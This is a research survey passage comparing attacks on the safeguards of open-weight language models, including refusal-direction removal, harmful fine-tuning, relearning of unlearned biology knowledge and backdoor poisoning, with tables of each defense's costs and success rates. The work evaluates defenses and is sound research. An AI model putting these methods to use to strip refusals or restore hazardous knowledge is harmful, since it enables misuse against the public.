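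Zloczower and colleagues classified TAR, SEAM and AntiDote but didn't attack them. That omission hardly matters for TAR, because ordinary fine-tuning with a different step size was enough to break it. SEAM has failed against attackers who use no gradients. AntiDote hasn't been tested against an adaptive attacker, but it shares its template with Booster and CTRAP, which both failed.

Newer defenses can have the same problem. Gradient sealing, proposed in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, pushes the inputs of selected activation functions far below zero, where the functions are almost flat and pass on almost no gradient. The paper defines success against attackers who may choose any training method, but its main experiments use only ordinary fine-tuning with fixed settings.

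After 125 steps of that attack, the protected model scored 34.1% on hazardous biology, compared with 65.4% for an unprotected one. But a model protected with RMU, an older unlearning method, scored 34.8% in the same test. When Rosati and colleagues attacked RMU on a different model, its protection failed within 40 steps at four of the five step sizes. The attack in the gradient-sealing paper was therefore probably too weak to be a good test of either method. Gradient sealing also made almost no difference in a test of whether Qwen3.5-9B could learn facts it had never seen, when the attacker's data didn't overlap with the developer's.

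### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids this weakness because it keeps the knowledge out of the model rather than blocking access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The strictest version of the filter removed all of them, while another used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage of training. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

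The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. That contradicts Zloczower and colleagues' view that leaving out the material makes a model much less useful, at least for this subject and models of this size.

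Rosati and colleagues got a much less impressive result. One of the filtered models passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps with their largest step size, though with the next largest it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. Part of the disagreement may come from the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, so a model can improve by learning how the test works. They dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and used another version that doesn't show the model the choices. A rise to 60% on the ordinary test is weaker evidence that the model has learned the biology than a rise on either of these would be. Still, the 10,000-step result is for one kind of attack and shouldn't be treated as a guarantee.

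O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use knowledge supplied in the prompt. With the help of an AI model, they wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that somebody who can find the right passage could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. The model could still help a reader who doesn't understand the passage.

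They also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because even false documents taught them how to handle biology questions.

A developer has to choose the subjects to filter before pre-training, so filtering can't protect a model that already exists.

### What the attacker knows

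Two level 4 attackers with the same weights, data and computing power can get very different results if only one of them knows about the defense. An attacker who fine-tunes a SpecDef model in the ordinary way ruins it within a few steps. An attacker who recognizes the inserted layers can combine them with their neighbors and then fine-tune the model as usual.

An attack therefore needs two labels, one for what it uses and one for what the attacker has to know about the defense. Knowledge of the defense matters at level 3 too, where attackers largely overcame a decoy refusal direction by estimating the direction again. A claim that a defense resists level 4 attackers is incomplete if all the attackers in the test ignored the defense.

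An attacker may need to know very little about a defense. Zloczower and colleagues used the same attack on all six defenses without tuning it to any of them, so their attacker only had to know what such defenses have in common, which anyone can learn from published papers. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should assume that the attacker knows much more, including the exact training method.

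Knowing the method helps an attacker much less against data filtering. An attacker with the full list of removed documents still has to obtain those documents, or others that cover the same material.

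## Where known attacks and defenses fall, and whether the order holds

The table below sorts the main attacks by the minimum an attacker needs to carry them out. The costs come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Attack | Lowest level | Goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a separate adapter | 1 | Run the base model | None |
| Solving for TaylorMLP's hidden weights | 1 | Recover the disguised weights | At most 22 cents per model |
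| Combining SpecDef's inserted layers with their neighbors | 1, plus knowledge of the defense | Make fine-tuning fast again | A few matrix multiplications |
| Spectral DeTuning | 2 | Recover the base weights | 5 to 12 merged models, and under five minutes for Mistral-7B |
| Supplying the opening of an answer | 3 | Get past refusals | A few words of text |
| Removing the refusal direction | 3 | Remove refusals | Under $5 for 70 billion parameters |
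| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 4 | Remove refusals | Under $200 for 70 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | 4 | Usually none, because the damage is accidental | 100 examples in one test |
| Relearning after unlearning | 4 | Restore removed knowledge | Usually 20 to 130 training steps |
| Specialist training, as OpenAI tried on gpt-oss | 4 | Add knowledge | Perhaps millions of dollars |

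The cost of an attack depends more on the attacker's goal than on what the attacker holds. Removing refusals is cheap with or without gradients, while adding knowledge can be expensive even for an attacker who has everything. Recovering a secret base model costs very little but requires files that may not exist.

### What the defenses have faced

The next table lists the level each defense was meant for and how it did against attackers who train the model and those who don't. Unless noted otherwise, percentages are attack success rates from one experiment by Kuo and colleagues, on Llama 3.1 8B and the BeaverTails requests. With no added defense, removing the refusal direction succeeded on 99% of those requests and fine-tuning on 77%. A dash means that nobody outside the defense's own team appears to have tested that combination.

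| Defense | Designed for level | Without training (levels 1 to 3) | With training (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoREnc | 2, and limited 4 | Withstood Spectral DeTuning in its designers' test | Fine-tuning restored about three quarters of the lost score |
| TAR | 4 | 83% | 50%; relearned hazardous biology in 66 to 126 steps at four of five step sizes |
| Vaccine | 4 | 79% | 57%; an adaptive attack added 50 to 71 points |
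| RepNoise | 4 | 87% | 76%; relearned hazardous biology in 30 to 40 steps at four of five step sizes |
| SEAM | 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Booster | 4 | Still vulnerable | 72%; an adaptive attack added 20 to 42 points |
| CTRAP | 4 | — | An adaptive attack added 23 to 38 points |
| SDD | 4 | — | An adaptive attack added 69 to 71 points |
| AntiDote | 4 | — | 5% to 10% of answers unsafe in its designers' test |
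| Gradient sealing | 4 | — | No better than an older method against a weak attack |
| SpecDef | 4 | Simple arithmetic undoes it | Stops most attackers who don't recognize it |
| DLR-Lock | 4 | — | At least 6.4 times as much arithmetic in its designers' test |
| Data filtering | 4 | — | Withstood 10,000 steps in its designers' test; one model relearned in about 126 steps in another |
| ReFAT | 3 | Success fell from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B | No clear benefit in TamperBench |
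| ART | 3 | 65% | 77% |
| Wrong answers after refusals are gone | 3 | Met its targets on seven of eight models, but repeated questions got around it | Training on outside harmful answers undid much of it |

Rosati and colleagues report the relearning figures for TAR and RepNoise. ReFAT simulates removing the refusal direction during training, much as ART does. Young reports its level 3 result, and Hossain and colleagues tested it at level 4.

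Most of the dashes are in the column for attacks without training. TamperBench doesn't fill them, because all nine of its attacks use gradients, including the one that leaves the weights unchanged and uses them to find the best change to the model's internal representations. When Hossain and colleagues applied Booster, SDD and two other defenses themselves, the average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even a much better result would not have shown that the models could resist an attacker who removes a direction.

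### When resisting one level implies resisting another

The argument that a cipher secure against a strong attacker is also secure against weaker ones carries over to released weights. Let H be everything an attacker holds and A(H) the set of attacks that somebody could carry out with it. For one model and one goal, let w(H) be the success rate of the best attack in A(H). If a second attacker holds H′, which contains all of H and something more, then

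A(H) ⊆ A(H′), so w(H) ≤ w(H′)

If the best attack with H′ succeeds less than 10% of the time, so does the best attack with H.

Nobody can measure w(H′) directly. Researchers try a short list of attacks and report the highest success rate, which can be far below w(H′). A good result at level 4 therefore implies resistance at level 3 only if the list includes the level 3 attacks or another attack that succeeds at least as often.

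Tests of these defenses have often included only training attacks. In Kuo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning succeeded on 50% of requests against TAR, an apparent improvement on 77%, but removing the refusal direction succeeded on 83%. A level 4 attacker can do either, so TAR's level 4 result in this experiment should be at least 83%. By the same reasoning, Vaccine's result rises from 57% to 79% and SEAM's from 73% to 98%.

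Fine-tuning was the weaker attack even on the undefended model, with a rate of 77% compared with 99% for direction removal. The comparison is somewhat unfair because direction removal again had 96 tries at each request. The rates also vary between experiments. In Kuo and colleagues' main comparison, TAR held direction removal to 26%, which was still about five times the rate without an attack.

These results don't contradict the inequality. They contradict the assumption that a few fine-tuning runs represent everything a level 4 attacker can do.

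The reverse pattern is less surprising, because the order gives no reason to expect that resisting a weaker attacker should help against a stronger one. ART helps against direction removal but not against fine-tuning, and ReFAT seems to have the same weakness.

Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch when the attacker had a different goal, planting a backdoor. They tested Vaccine and RepNoise, two defenses designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, against an attack that calculates new values for some of the weights. RepNoise reduced the attack's success when the model was classifying film reviews but not when it was classifying news. Vaccine helped some models and made others much easier to attack. They suggest that training a model to resist small disturbances may have made the attacker's equations easier to solve. The results show that resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to other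 ways of changing weights, although this isn't a pure level 3 attack, because such editing methods normally use some gradients to choose their targets.

DLR-Lock has a similar gap. The locking factor that Sakamoto and colleagues define depends on the attack that takes the least effort. Nobody seems to have checked whether removing the refusal direction takes more effort on the locked model than on the original. If it doesn't, the factor for "answer harmful requests" is about 1, however much the lock slows training.

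Even two tests at the same level can differ in unreported ways. Some recent models can reason at length before answering, and Russinovich notes that researchers rarely report whether this mode was on in tampering studies. The mode affects how often attacks succeed, and an attacker who runs the model can force it on or off.

### Many adapters and data are different kinds of advantage

The four levels form a single ladder only by definition. Real attackers don't have to collect things in that order.

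Let A stand for more adapters from the same base, D for data and the ability to run the model, and G for gradients. Computing gradients means running the model on some text, so G always comes with D. But neither D nor G provides A. An attacker who starts with one adapter can therefore reach the top by two main routes:

- one adapter → A → A and D → A, D and G
- one adapter → D → D and G → A, D and G

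The upper route is the ranking from level 1 to level 4. Most people who attack an open-weight model follow the lower route. They download one release, write or find some data, and train on it.

Someone with A but not D can sometimes recover a secret base. Someone with D and G but only one merged model can't, because training that model further adds no information about which base the developer started from. (The developer's own training data and code might help, since the attacker could check which candidate base turns into the released model.)

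D has its own advantage when all of a developer's models share a safety update. Spectral DeTuning can't remove the refusals that come from that update, but an attacker with one version and a few dozen requests can look for the refusal direction and remove it.

Neither A nor D includes the other, so neither attacker is stronger in general. The attackers form a partial order, which means that some pairs can't be ranked. Even an attacker with D and G doesn't outrank one with A alone. This matters for developers who keep their base weights secret, because an attacker could still recover the base of a model that passes every fine-tuning test once the developer publishes a few sibling models.

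The amount of data an attacker holds also complicates the order. The level 3 attacks on refusal typically compare dozens of harmful and harmless requests. Russinovich describes a training method, GRP-Obliteration, that removes refusals with a single unlabeled prompt. Gradients can evidently make up for a shortage of data, so an attacker with one prompt and gradients doesn't rank clearly above or below an attacker with a thousand prompts and no gradients.

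### Eleven attacks on the same models

The best evidence on how attacks relate to each other comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each training run. A published TAR model brought the total to 65. To study refusals, they also took nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

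Five of the 11 attacks only change the prompt, and the other six tamper with the model. Of those six, two alter the model's internal representations, one deletes its least important weights, and three fine-tune it, one of them on harmless text. None of the 11 removes a refusal direction. Seven use gradients, including two prompt attacks that use them to search for effective strings of text.

Che and colleagues scored each unlearning method by how much hazardous knowledge it removed and how much general ability it cost:

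score = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (drop in biology accuracy needed to reach guessing)

Circuit breaking did best. It lowered biology accuracy from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the measure of general ability by only about 0.01. Its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered biology accuracy almost as much, to 28%, but scored only 0.09 because the model could barely write fluent text.

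The prompt attacks achieved little, with the best leaving biology accuracy between 27% and 39% across the eight methods. The best tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71% for every method except TAR. A single training step raised it by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50.

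TAR reached only 36%, and one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. This fits Rosati and colleagues' results, since their successful attacks on TAR took more steps on average than any of Che and colleagues' runs.

### What one attack predicts about another

Che and colleagues then looked for patterns across the 65 models. Each model has 11 numbers, one for how much each attack raised its biology accuracy. They used principal component analysis to search for a few combinations of these numbers that account for most of the differences between models. Models with better unlearning scores counted for more.

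Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, so the 11 attacks seem to exploit overlapping weaknesses. But a single "resistance score" would still omit important information, because the strongest combination separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on relevant data from the other attacks. A model's results against prompts therefore predict fairly little about its results against training.

The pattern looked even simpler for refusals, where three combinations explained 96% of the variation. But differences among nine models can involve at most eight independent combinations, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The 65 biology models also aren't fully independent, since most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

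One attack can help predict another's success if their success is correlated, or if the first reliably does at least as well as the second and so provides an upper limit. The success of attacks that deleted weights, altered representations or fine-tuned on harmless text correlated with that of the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of a model's worst result against prompts, from a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83 when each prediction used four attacks.

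Fine-tuning on relevant data was more useful as an upper limit. The better of two such attacks, one using LoRA and one adjusting all the weights, matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team hadn't seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

This is some of the best evidence that the order holds in practice, though only for attacks that change the prompt. Testing only fine-tuning underestimated what a level 4 attacker could do to the five exceptions, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can also type in the Institute's prompt. Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that the underestimate can be much larger when the attack left out of the test edits the weights.

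Predictions also depended on the goal. Success on the usual biology questions did not strongly predict success on a different set of biology tests from the Institute. On the nine refusal models, fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation between the two kinds of attack.

### Grading attackers by effort

Fine-tuning was also one of the attacks that needed the least compute in Che and colleagues' study. It took between 1 and 16 passes forward and backward through the model, while one gradient-guided prompt search took up to 25,600 forward passes. A ranking by what attackers hold can't show this difference in compute.

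*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) grades attacks by computing effort instead. It borrows the term "work factor" from computer security, where a system's strength is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, and computing gradients takes about another 4NL. Adding up these operations puts very different attacks on the same scale.

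They tested ten models with three kinds of prompt attack. One wraps the request in ready-made templates, another has a second language model rewrite it, and the third uses gradients to search for a string to add to it. Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has worked on half of the requests.

The computation needed for the gradient search rose from 20 trillion operations on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter version. For templates it rose only from 8 to 23 trillion, and templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. The larger model is therefore much safer against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but hardly safer against one that needs little. On one safety-trained model, the easiest category of harmful request took about a fifth as much computation as the hardest.

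Their results include another case where the order failed in testing. On seven of the eight instruction-tuned models that they attacked directly, the gradient search succeeded less often than either attack without gradients. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient search succeeded 36% of the time, templates 86% and rewriting 98%. A developer who tested this model only with the gradient search, which needs the most access, would have thought it fairly safe.

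Extra safety training changed the pattern again. Success rates fell from 98% to 75% for rewriting and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for the gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while the gradient search produces strings that no person would write.

Attackers can also use gradients from a model other than their target. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues found using the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. A ranking by what attackers hold should therefore specify which model's gradients they can compute.

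Measuring effort has its own blind spots. All three attacks change only the prompt, so the attacker pays again for each new request, while someone who fine-tunes a model pays once. Consider the earlier attack that trained Llama 2 7B on 10 harmful examples for five steps. If each example is about 300 tokens long, the model processes 15,000 tokens, which takes roughly

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 15,000 = 630 trillion operations

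The gradient search took about 500 trillion operations per request on an 8-billion-parameter model. The two attacks used different models and measures of success, but fine-tuning would probably take less computation for anyone with more than a couple of requests. Comparing computation also leaves out the effort of finding data, and no amount of computation will produce a second adapter that the developer never released.

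### Grading attackers by when they act

Li and colleagues' survey divides attacks and defenses by whether they happen before, during or after fine-tuning. Poisoning a base model that other people will adapt counts as an attack before fine-tuning, slipping bad examples into their training data as one during it, and publishing a malicious adapter as one after it.

This grading suits attacks in which the victim will later change the model, a case the four levels leave out. It also lets a defender ask whether a repair made at one stage will stop an attack made at another.

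The survey's experiments suggest that it often won't. In one, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests beginning with a Shakespeare-style quotation, then tried to repair the models by deleting suspicious weights. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with safety training, the backdoor's success rate fell from 84% to 44%. On the base version, the repair destroyed what little tendency to refuse the model had. The backdoor's success rate rose from 64% to 98%, and the share of harmful requests answered without the quotation rose from 4% to 88%.

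Timing is less helpful for sorting people who download a finished model and change their own copy. Hossain and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce any defense during or after someone else's fine-tuning, so only protections built in before release remain. The survey also leaves out attacks that change only the input, such as supplying the opening of an answer. Direction removal and harmful fine-tuning both happen after release, but they differ in what the attacker needs to hold.
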